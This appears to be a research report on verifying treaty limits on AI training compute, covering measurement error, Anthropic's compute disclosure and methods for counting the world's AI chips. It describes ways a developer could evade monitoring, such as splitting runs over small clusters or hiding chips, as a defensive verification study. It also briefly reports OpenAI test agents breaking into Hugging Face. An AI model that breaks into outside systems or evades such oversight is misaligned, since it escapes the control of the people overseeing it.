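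A violator might also spread one training run over many small sites, since 63 clusters of 16 H100s hold about 1,000 chips in total. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and it restricts research into distributed training. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite existing work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips, and the lower bandwidth would make such a network harder to notice.

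### Higher limits

Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent models so powerful that people lose control of them, and they propose counting operations in the hardware. In the most secure version, a tamper-proof processor next to each AI chip records the operations and attaches a signed receipt to every intermediate result. Adding up the receipts gives the total number of operations used to produce the finished model. A treaty could then use a single fixed threshold, because there would be almost no measurement error to allow for.

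The device does not exist yet, and the proposal expects it to need several years of research. A simpler version, which uses the chip's built-in software to stop it after a licensed number of operations, could be ready within a year but is easier to tamper with. Developers could also evade limits on individual chips by dividing a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. If governments banned runs above 10^25 FLOP before any of this worked and relied on outside estimates that could be off by a factor of 3, they would reliably catch only runs of about 9 × 10^25 or more. The proposal instead uses 10^25 as a trigger for closer scrutiny, which can tolerate much more error because a missed run at 2 × 10^25 would add just one model to the dozens already above the line.

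Miotti and colleagues' plan relies on licences for AI development below the level it bans. According to ControlAI's own brief, applicants for a training licence must present detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. A separate licence for data centres and cloud providers is meant to keep large amounts of computing power out of unregulated AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists on-site inspectors, a register of chip locations, satellite and aerial surveillance, and monitoring of electricity use as parts of the plan. It lists no method of finding hidden facilities for the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues or by Aguirre.

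The speed cap in *A Narrow Path* would make its training ban much easier to check. If the cap applies to each data centre, as the licence does, the largest legal one would have about 10,000 H100s and take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Reaching it in one year would take nearly 80,000 H100s, about eight times the cap. An observer who could estimate a facility's capacity with an error factor of 3 would have a 93% chance of noticing an eightfold breach, without knowing what the chips were training. However, the largest AI data centres already exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents, so the cap would force their owners to dismantle most of their capacity or split it up.

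Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and calls for hard, unambiguous limits. His proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP was, at the time, more than anyone had used to train a model. He admits that a compute cap, unless it is quite low, probably would not stop human-level AI that could disrupt society, so he would control models below the cap through liability law and safety licences. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates of their compute every quarter. Later, chips would certify the totals cryptographically, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running.

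His counting rule would make a model's total hard for outsiders to estimate. According to the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, the total includes the compute used to prepare the model's data and to train any larger model that generated data for it. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, then uses its output to train a smaller one with another 2 × 10^26. The smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10^27 and breaks the ban. An outsider who estimated the second run perfectly but did not know about the first would put the model at a fifth of the limit.

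Aguirre's speed cap is even harder to check from outside. A site with fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot exceed the cap on its own, so a good estimate of its capacity could show that its owner is complying. For a larger site, a capacity estimate cannot show this, because the observer cannot see how many of the chips are serving one system.

The consequences of a twofold breach are also harder to judge at 10^27 FLOP than at 10^24. Many developers have trained models above 10^24, so we know what a modest overshoot produces there. Epoch AI has published no estimate above 10^27 for any run, and nobody can point to a harmless model at 2 × 10^27. If the cap does mark the point where danger begins, there is no safe margin above it, and any allowance for measurement error has to be made below the cap.

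### Room between two limits

Three of the four proposals set the ban at 100 times the level at which a developer must report a run or obtain a licence. This gap works as an allowance for measurement error, although none of the proposals presents it as one. To show a violation, an outside monitor needs to prove only that a secret run passed 10^22 FLOP and that nobody declared it, not that the run passed 10^24.

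The formula from the previous section gives the chance that an undeclared run just reaching the ban threshold will trigger an alarm. As before, the monitor sets its alarm line so that a developer exactly at the reporting limit has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

| Error factor | Ban only | Reporting from a tenth of the ban | Reporting from a hundredth of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 96% | over 99% |
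| 10 | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 31 | 5% | 29% | 71% |

With a ban alone, the monitor is no more likely to accuse this developer than one that stopped just short of the threshold. A hundredfold gap between the reporting threshold and the ban is easily wide enough for an error factor of 3, and works nearly as well for a factor of 10. The middle column applies to the MIRI draft's rules on further training of an older model. This counts as a training run, so developers must report it from 10^22 FLOP, but it is banned only from 10^23. Because that gap is only tenfold, an outside monitor with an error factor of 10 would miss half of the undeclared runs that reached the ban threshold.

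The gap does not help outsiders catch developers who declare a run and then exceed what they declared. If a laboratory registers a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and continues to 2 × 10^24, outsiders would have to distinguish a run at twice the limit from a legal one, and even with an error factor of 3 they would usually fail. Only people with access to the training records could do much better.

False alarms are also more frequent at the lower threshold, because far more developers work near 10^22 FLOP than near 10^24. This is tolerable if an alarm leads to a question or a visit, but the MIRI draft may allow a harsher response. Its presumption about superintelligence covers unauthorised development that violates "the limits described in Article IV", and that article contains both the reporting threshold and the ban. If forgetting to declare a run could raise the same suspicion as carrying out a banned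 one, much of the benefit of having two limits would be lost. Negotiators could fix this by applying the presumption only to violations of the ban.

### Limits that have to fall

The dangerous amount of compute falls as developers find ways to get the same capability from less, and the analysis above doesn't account for this. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines the test scores of 179 models into a single scale of capability, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the training method stays the same. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods.

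At that sixfold annual rate, a threefold error in measuring compute equals about seven months of progress in methods (log 3 / log 6 = 0.61 years), and a tenfold error equals about 15 months. A violator who exceeds the limit by a factor of 3 undetected gains a seven-month lead over developers who obey it, which could matter a great deal between rivals. But if governments revised the limit only once a year, it would be out of date by a factor of 6 before each revision, and halving the monitor's error would not reduce that gap.

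The estimate is itself very uncertain, ranging across the three Llama families from no decline to a fiftyfold decline each year. A threefold error equals just over three months of decline at the fiftyfold rate, but a full year at the older estimate of threefold a year, which Scher and colleagues used.

To hold capability constant at the central rate, a ban that starts at 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 2.8 × 10^25 after two. The MIRI draft has less room to lower its ban, which would fall to 1.7 × 10^23 in the first year. If the reporting threshold stayed at 10^22, the gap between the two would shrink from a factor of 100 to a factor of 17, and an outside monitor with an error factor of 10 would catch an undeclared run at the new ban threshold 64% of the time, down from 95%. Lowering the reporting threshold as well would restore the gap, but hobbyists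 would soon have to file declarations.

The amount of hardware needed for a given result also shrinks. After about two years and four months, 16 H100s would achieve in a month what 1,000 achieve in a month today, and the draft leaves clusters of 16 unmonitored. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that falling limits harm the search for hidden chips more than the supervision of declared ones, because inspectors monitor each declared chip individually. An outside monitor would thus need the same precision as before while looking for ever smaller sites.

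This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on training methods. If the restrictions worked, the decline would slow and the original limits would last longer. Enforcing the restrictions would depend on interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations and whistleblowers, since a better training method leaves no trace in chip sales or satellite images.

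The proposals also allow their limits to be changed. Aguirre would let an international agency lower the limit, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would convene an expert panel to revise theirs regularly. The MIRI draft would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

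## The Claude models that outsiders placed too high

Outside estimates of frontier training runs usually go unchecked because developers keep the true figures secret. Anthropic partly disclosed its own figures on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer and co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many had taken considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

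Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same points on X that day. IT之家 reported that McCandlish accepted that the disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage to its competitors, but thought the matter too important to keep secret. Two American state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so the disclosure is a rare test of whether outsiders can correctly judge if a model exceeds a legal threshold.

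Anthropic's statement is only a partial test. Anthropic gave no compute total for any model and did not list the models below 10^26 FLOP. "Most" refers to the number of models, so a small one such as Claude Haiku 5.5 counts as much as the far larger Fable 5.2. The statement would still be true if every Fable model had used more than 10^26 FLOP, as long as some of the models below that threshold had been at the frontier when they came out.

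Anthropic did not publish its accounting method either. According to backslashN, a post on X clarified that the figure includes post-training, the stage after the main training run when developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning and behaviour. Post-training is no longer a small addition. In a joint 2025 essay, writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

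Anthropic's figure may or may not include several other uses of compute. Developers use existing models to write training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the main run. They also train "reward models" to score answers during reinforcement learning, and they train small models to imitate larger ones (distillation). Vladimir Nesov, the forum estimator who revised his guess about Claude after the disclosure, suspects that Anthropic distilled Claude Opus 4.8 partly from a bigger model, Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could be below 10^26 by Anthropic's count but above it under Anthony Aguirre's proposed treaty rule, which adds the compute of any larger model that supplied training data.

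### The estimates before the disclosure

Epoch AI's August 2026 table, from the best-known public database, gave no compute figure for any Claude model released that year, so it offered almost no estimates to test. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile of a model released in February 2026, scores its capability at 156 and ranks it second among the 155 models tracked at the time. Outsiders could therefore learn how capable Opus 4.6 was relative to other models, but not how much compute it took.

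Others were more willing to guess. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter issue on Opus 4.6, estimated the model's size from its price, the prices and sizes of similar models, and chip supply and demand. Nesov went further and gave a figure for the training compute of the Opus 4 models.

| Estimate before the disclosure | Training compute | Stated interval | What the disclosure implies |
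|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, initial training of the Opus 4 models | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | None | Probably at least three times too high for those released in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Claude models released in 2026 | No figure | None | Nothing to test |
| Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | The same range | Nothing, because the model dates from 2025 |

The first row is marked "probably" because Anthropic did not name the models. Nesov reads the statement as covering Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5.0, though Opus 4.5 strictly falls outside it because it came out in November 2025. He thinks the Mythos and Fable models could well have taken more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

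Nesov's estimate, the only numerical one for a 2026 model, came without an interval, so nobody can say whether the true value fell within one. If Nesov had attached one of Epoch AI's grades, the answer would have depended on which one. An error factor of 3 gives an interval from 10^26 to 9 × 10^26, which excludes any model below the threshold. A factor of 10 extends the interval down to 3 × 10^25, which covers the 7.3 × 10^25 implied by Nesov's revised inputs. If "considerably less" means something like 10^25, only the Speculative grade, with its factor of 31, would have been wide enough, and only just.

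The disclosure therefore gives no reason to think that Epoch AI's wider grades are too narrow, but it suggests that the errors lean toward overestimation. The intervals give equal probability to overestimates and underestimates, whereas Kaplan says that overestimates were typical. He did not list the estimates he had in mind, so it is hard to judge how typical overestimates were.

### Why the estimates were probably too high

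According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, Kaplan explains the low totals by saying that better training methods have contributed more to recent gains in capability than extra compute has. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he concedes that he cannot see their data. Neither explained how the outside estimators went wrong, so the following explanation is an inference. Outsiders look at a developer's capability, spending or chips, assume that it turns compute into results at the usual rate, and overestimate its compute if it is more efficient than that.

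Epoch AI's benchmark method estimates a model's compute from curves fitted to other models' test scores. If a developer reaches a given score with a sixth of the usual compute, the method overestimates the compute sixfold. It would put a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of a 10^26 limit, at 3 × 10^26.

The age of the models used for comparison could alone explain a gap of that size. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, a curve fitted to models a year older than the one being examined gives an estimate six times too high, and a curve fitted to models six months older gives one 2.4 times too high.

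To address this problem, Epoch AI suggests in its guide fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used only those at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also advises leaving the resulting estimates out of any study of how compute relates to test scores, since they are calculated by assuming that relationship. Restricting the fit by efficiency helps as long as some efficient developers publish their compute, but if the most efficient ones keep it secret, estimators have no suitable models to fit.

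Epoch AI's tests on held-out models cannot detect this bias, because they also use only models whose compute is known. The method could therefore pass all of these tests and still overestimate the compute of every training run by developers who don't disclose it.

The bias may have grown in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed data from OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the main training run. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. If better methods account for much of the change, a curve fitted to models from 2024 or 2025 is further off now than it would have been a year ago. But broad measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much, so nobody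 knows how much further off it is.

Spending is an even less precise guide to the size of a training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. MIRI estimated in 2025 that a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million, or 1% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. Most of the rest must have gone to other things, such as serving customers, running experiments, producing synthetic data and training smaller models. An outsider who assumed that even a tenth of the quarter's spending went into a single run would put that run at 10^27 FLOP.

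Epoch AI recommends checking benchmark estimates against what is known about a developer's resources. This check could show that an estimate for a small laboratory is impossible, but it would have ruled out very little for Anthropic. Anthropic's spending in one quarter could in principle have paid for 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

Nesov worked mainly from hardware and costs, and his account of his mistake only partly fits the general explanation. He had assumed that Anthropic used the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, training in 8-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, these would take 87 days to perform 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses 25,000 H100s, training in 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the speed of each chip. These would take 84 days to perform 7.3 × 10^25 operations. The estimate falls about fourfold because he assumes half as many chips running at half the speed for nearly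 the same time.

By his own estimate, he was wrong by a factor of two about the hardware and by another factor of two about the number format. The second mistake has little to do with Anthropic being unusually efficient. An observer who had counted the chips correctly and known the length of the training run to the day could still have made it.

### Compliant runs above the line, capable models below it

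Suppose that 10^26 FLOP had been a treaty limit and that the Opus 4 models were below it, as Nesov now believes. A monitor who trusted Nesov's original estimate to within a factor of 3 would have set the threshold for reporting a violation at 3 × 10^26, exactly equal to that estimate. With any lower threshold, the monitor would have falsely accused Anthropic, and would have repeated the accusation for each new Opus 4 release because every estimate relied on the same assumptions. American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests were once too high in a similar way.

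Anthropic would have had trouble clearing itself in public. A violator would also say that most of its runs were below the limit, and outsiders cannot check such a statement, so a party accused of violating a treaty would need to open its training records to somebody. Anthropic's statement is easier to believe because McCandlish used it to argue for a lower regulatory threshold, which he expected to bring more Claude models under regulation and to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. But a company also has commercial reasons to present itself as more efficient than its rivals.

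The other mistake is to miss capable models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define the frontier models that carry safety obligations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to check. Illinois has followed with a similar framework. If a leading model was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a law that relies on this number alone will produce no evidence about it.

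In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law, SB 53, did not apply to the attack. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on a compute threshold alone.

Overestimates can hide a gap like this. Anyone who believed that the Opus 4 models had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have thought that a threshold of 10^26 easily covered them. Public estimates that are too high can therefore harm a compliant developer under a treaty and also reassure lawmakers about a threshold that no longer works.

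Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers, which would cover many more models. But if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. After that, regulators would need to lower the threshold to 10^24 to cover the same capabilities, and many more developers would reach it.

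### Whether compute still tracks capability

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind raised a more basic objection in 2025, that even a perfect measurement of training compute would not be enough to judge what a model can do. When the EU drafted its AI Act, they explain, the main training run used 90% to 99% of all training compute, and using more compute in that run reliably produced a better model. Reasoning training weakened that link. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of PhD-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model they believe it was built on. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. Distillation also weakens the link, as do tools such as web search and coding environments, which improve what a finished model can do without further training.

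Anthropic's own capability index, which combines many benchmarks, includes two models released in February 2025. GPT-4.5 scores 137 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140.5. Epoch AI's latest estimate for GPT-4.5 is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet ends at 1.0 × 10^26. A ban at 10^26 FLOP based on these estimates would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored higher. The difference in score is small, though, and according to 机器之心, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only in their public one.

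On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. backslashN's example was Plan A, a proposal under which developers would publish their advances in training methods. This is supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. If a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner, perhaps before anyone is monitoring them. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, added that a covert project would be easier than assumed under Plan A, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

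Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement doesn't rule out that its strongest models are above the line. He supposed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods discovered since then need a third of the compute for the same result. A developer using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Under the earlier hardware assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s for a month or 10,000 for ten months, and a project that large would be hard to hide.

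This is a fair answer for the present, but it relies on an outsider's guess about a secret training run, and the same outsider had just cut a similar guess by a factor of four. If Fable 5 took 7 × 10^25 FLOP instead, the new methods would reduce that to a little over 2 × 10^25, which 10,000 H100s could do in ten weeks. The answer will also weaken over time. If the compute needed falls sixfold each year, a 10^26 FLOP run will shrink in about three and a half years to what 16 H100s can do in a year. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, but it would also restrict research into training methods. Plan A would publish the results of such research, so the objection is much stronger against Plan A.

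Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its internal research. A ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP would then fail to slow the frontier, however well it was enforced. Even if developers could do without larger runs, Anthropic's plans suggest that such runs are still worthwhile. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

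OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing common limits on pretraining loss instead of compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thought this "directionally much better than just compute", because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Kaplan agrees that loss is a useful early warning but objects to making it the limit. Loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on Anthropic's index (137 against 149). Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for it. And a limit on loss could push them towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

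Another drawback of loss for open-source monitoring is that outsiders cannot measure it. OpenAI calculates its loss figures on its own private code, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that Anthropic uses different data, so the two companies' figures are not comparable. Outsiders can test the capability of released models, but that leaves out the most advanced ones. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Kaplan therefore wants to combine several measures and to have independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to that of staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting such evaluators.

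Training compute still has some advantages over these alternatives. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind point out that a developer decides roughly how much to use before a run begins, that an auditor can check the figure afterwards, and that it can be compared across companies. They would use it alongside tests of what models can do to pick out those that deserve a closer look. They suggest that governments could also regulate whole organisations rather than single models.

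Kaplan's view of compute also suggests focusing on organisations. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company can spread that work over thousands of jobs, each far below 10^26 FLOP, so an agreement would have to limit how many chips the company has to slow it down.

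## Counting the world's AI chips

An agreement can limit how many chips a company or country holds only if someone knows how many exist and who has them. Outsiders can estimate chip numbers more precisely than the compute used in a secret training run. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database, most 90% intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, whereas the best grade for an estimate of training compute allows for a factor of three. But the world has so many AI chips that an error of even a few percent could leave enough uncounted for an enormous training run.

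### From revenue to chips

Chip designers rarely publish how many chips they sell, but listed companies must report their revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains how to estimate the number of chips sold from that revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch's researchers start with its revenue from data-centre computing hardware, which was about $102 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2025. They split this among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors about each product. Then they divide each model's revenue by an average price based on press reports and analysts' estimates.

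The estimated number of chips is sensitive to the assumed price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. That implies about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, but 800,000 fewer at $30,000.

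Huang's figures also provide a check on the finished estimate. For sales outside China up to October 2025, Epoch AI calculates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell. Huang's figures were 4 million and 3 million. The totals differ by only 2% because Epoch's higher Hopper count partly offsets its lower Blackwell count. One Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the gap is larger in computing capacity, where Epoch's estimate is 7%, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, below the total implied by Huang's figures. The check was also not blind, because Epoch had already adjusted its Hopper prices partly to fit what Huang said.

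Google's custom chips, the TPUs, take more steps. Google buys them from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for 2025. Custom processors made up around 65% of that, or $13 billion, and Google probably accounted for $12 billion of it. Nobody publishes a price per TPU, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit margin:

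price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Plausible margins range from 50% to 65% of the sale price. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at the lower margin and $14,300 at the higher one, so the same budget would buy over 40% more chips at the lower margin. The TPU v7's estimated price is $12,000, with a range from $9,800 to $14,700. One research firm put it at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money than the $12,000 estimate.

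In January 2026 Epoch AI used a different approach to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the actual number. Epoch had relied on satellite images and company statements about two large data centres, which together held about a million chips, and on guesses about what share of all Trainium2 chips were there. If Amazon had declared 1.4 million chips under a treaty, a monitor who trusted Epoch's estimate would have concluded that 1.1 million chips, equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, were undeclared.

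A supply-side forecast came much closer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley predicted 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year, based on how the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had allocated its advanced packaging, one of the last steps in making an AI chip. Adding roughly 300,000 from 2024 gives Amazon's total. Packaging is a good place to count because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, TSMC has no rival at comparable scale. They also note that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. These suppliers' capacity limits how many advanced chips can be made, but it doesn't show where the chips went.

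Chinese chip designers differ widely in how much they disclose. Cambricon's annual report for 2025 gives sales of 117,436 units, so Epoch AI only had to subtract about 7,200 small chips meant for other devices. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts, whose detailed estimates for 2025 range from 700,000 to 805,000 chips. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch settled on about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000), a narrow range given that the published figures differ fourfold.

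The total is biased downward because the database leaves out several smaller designers and the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch thinks these together make up less than 10% of the world's capacity. The database also counts chips that owners have scrapped, which biases the total upward. Nvidia's computing revenue of $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 would have bought roughly 900,000 A100s, or 300,000 H100-equivalents. If their owners have since scrapped them all, honest declarations would fall 300,000 H100-equivalents short of cumulative sales.

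### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides the total among companies. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts estimate that Microsoft buys about 21% of the total, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. Epoch then compares these shares with what the companies spend on buildings and equipment. A constant 11% share would have meant that Meta spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia hardware in 2025, which seemed unlikely during an AI boom, so Epoch raised its share to about 13%. Epoch also adds 3% to 6% to the largest buyers' chip counts because they pay less per chip.

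Other owners' holdings are easier to estimate. Epoch AI assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon, and the models Nvidia designed for China to Chinese buyers. It estimates xAI's holdings from the capacity of two sites near Memphis, where xAI ran nearly all its own chips. By this method, Epoch finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

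About a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity has no full breakdown by owner. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, it belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses and research laboratories.

The estimates below are much more precise for some owners than for others. Those for Chinese purchases come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and the rest come from Epoch AI.

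| What is counted | Central estimate | Published range | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by the cloud company CoreWeave, end of 2025 | 852,000 H100-equivalents | 811,000 to 866,000 | 1.03 |
| Huawei chips, 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 450,000 to 620,000 | 1.2 |
| China's legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 H100-equivalents | 395,000 to 570,000 | 1.2 |
| Amazon's Trainium2, from data-centre evidence | 1.9 million chips | 1.3 to 2.7 million | 1.4 |
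| Chips smuggled into China, 2024 and 2025 | None given here | 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 2.3 |

CoreWeave has the narrowest range because it published its number of chips and its power capacity when it prepared to sell shares. Smuggled chips have the widest range because the people who know the number are hiding it. Hidden chips like these would be the main concern under an agreement, so the database's average precision overstates how well it would reveal violations.

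Even a perfect list of owners would not show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI credits it to the companies that own the hardware. Epoch AI also doesn't try to determine which country each chip is in. To enforce a cap on how many chips a developer uses, a monitor would need rental contracts as well as sales records.

### The million chips left over

Koopmanschap and Barten used the ownership data to estimate how much hardware someone could hide. They count 15.7 million chips, out of a world total of 20.2 million, as traced to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. They think investigators could probably trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They based this last figure on judgement rather than calculation.

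The paper's figures for "chips" are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gives a matching total of about 20 million in that unit, and the paper's figure for China, 1.12 million, makes sense only in that unit. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million chips of a single Nvidia model, the H20, which would already exceed the paper's figure. Nvidia had heavily downgraded the H20 to satisfy American export rules, so those chips count as only 220,000 H100-equivalents. The central estimates for China's legally purchased Nvidia chips (400,000), AMD chips (about 20,000) and two years of Huawei production (710,000) add up to 1.13 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly the paper's figure.

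Inspectors counting physical chips in China would find far more than 1.12 million, since the H20s and Huawei's chips alone total about 2.7 million. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports a similar difference in Epoch's newer estimates from customs records, in which China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing capacity. An agreement would therefore have to say whether it limits the number of chips or their computing capacity. Even H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk says an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

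The customs-based share of 10% is also nearly twice the 5.5% share in the ownership data (1.12 million out of 20.2 million). The two are not strictly comparable, because the customs estimate tracks chips by country rather than by owner and runs into 2026, while the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Still, a treaty monitor would have to explain the difference before using either number to accuse anyone.

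The world total has also grown since the paper's figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, and the later total of about 20 million covers sales through 2025. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the capacity added each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Designers sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so at that rate they would sell about 25 million in 2026, bringing the total to roughly 45 million. If the shares have stayed the same, about 35 million of these would be traceable to a company, 2.5 million would be Chinese and 7.5 million would belong to others, and the unaccounted million would have grown to more than two million.

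### A few percent of a large stock

Suppose that outsiders knew the world total to within 5%, which is a smaller error than the one in the Nvidia comparison. Five percent of 20 million is a million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a million H100s running for 100 days perform

1,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 × 100 = 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is 35 times a limit of 10^26 FLOP and exceeds even the 10^27 bans that Miotti and Aguirre propose. Most of an error this size would come from wrong prices and market shares, so it isn't evidence that anybody has hidden a million chips. But nobody could detect a million hidden chips from the total.

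A monitor could compare its own estimate of the total with the sum of all declarations and raise an alarm when the estimate is much higher. If the estimate's 90% interval is one million chips either way, the alarm threshold must be one million above the declared total to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. The hidden stock would then have to reach two million chips, twice the margin of error, for the monitor to have a 95% chance of detecting it. The same doubling applies to training runs.

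The same reasoning shows how accurate a count of 20 million would have to be to reveal a hidden stock of a given size.

| Hidden H100s | Training compute in 100 days | Share of the world stock | Largest error that still gives 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.005% | ±0.0025% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.05% | ±0.025% |
| 100,000 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.5% | ±0.25% |
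| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 5% | ±2.5% |

Estimates built from revenue and average prices are unlikely to be precise enough for even the last row of the table. MIRI's draft treaty, which sets its ban at 10^24 FLOP, would need more precision than the first row requires.

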